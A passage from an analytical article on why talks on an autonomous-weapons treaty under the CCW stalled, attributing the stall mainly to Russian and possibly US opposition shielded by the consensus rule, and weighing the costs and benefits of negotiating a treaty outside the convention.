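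The consensus rule stops a treaty only if at least one party is determined to prevent it. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, after the United States had changed its policy, and adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The rule also makes it hard to tell how many parties oppose a treaty, because others need not object once Russia has. Løvold's account of the final hours mentions only Russian objections, so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text. A Swissinfo report quoted by Ziegler lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

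On this evidence, opposition to new law, protected by the consensus rule, explains the lack of treaty negotiations better than any problem with definitions. The Russian delegation would still have lacked permission to negotiate if the definitions had been more exact. This conclusion would need revising if Russia and the United States agreed to negotiate a binding protocol and the talks then stalled over which weapons it covered.

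### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to look outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, and the First Committee result suggests that a majority might support this. But the October resolution asked the CCW to negotiate, and some of the 163 governments may not want to move the talks to another forum.

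South Africa, for example, supports negotiations but not a change of forum. In a September statement, it called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject to processes outside the convention. India and South Korea also warned against fragmenting the effort, and Russia called discussion elsewhere counterproductive. On the other side, Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the convention. Panama had suggested another route, Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. That might not help much if such a conference also decided by consensus.

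The main argument against a separate treaty is that it would leave out the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against even calling for negotiations, and China abstained. If they stayed out, the treaty would not bind the armed forces that use the V2U, the Harpy or the Phalanx. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan would then be accepting limits on its own forces while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. In 2024 the Japanese government said it wanted effective rules that involved all the relevant states, not legally binding provisions.

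A CCW protocol would not necessarily solve this problem, because each protocol binds only the countries that join it. By May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then never ratify it. The CCW's advantage is that the major powers help write the text, which may make them more willing to follow it, though they can also weaken it. Governments that negotiated elsewhere could restore the predictability requirement that the GGE dropped in September and add the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but these stricter rules would apply to fewer armies.

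Such a treaty might still affect countries that did not join, for instance if its members stopped selling them components or refused to take part in operations that used the banned weapons. The effect would depend on which countries joined. A ban that included most of Europe could complicate American operations with European allies, but it would put much less pressure on Russia, which already fights without those allies.
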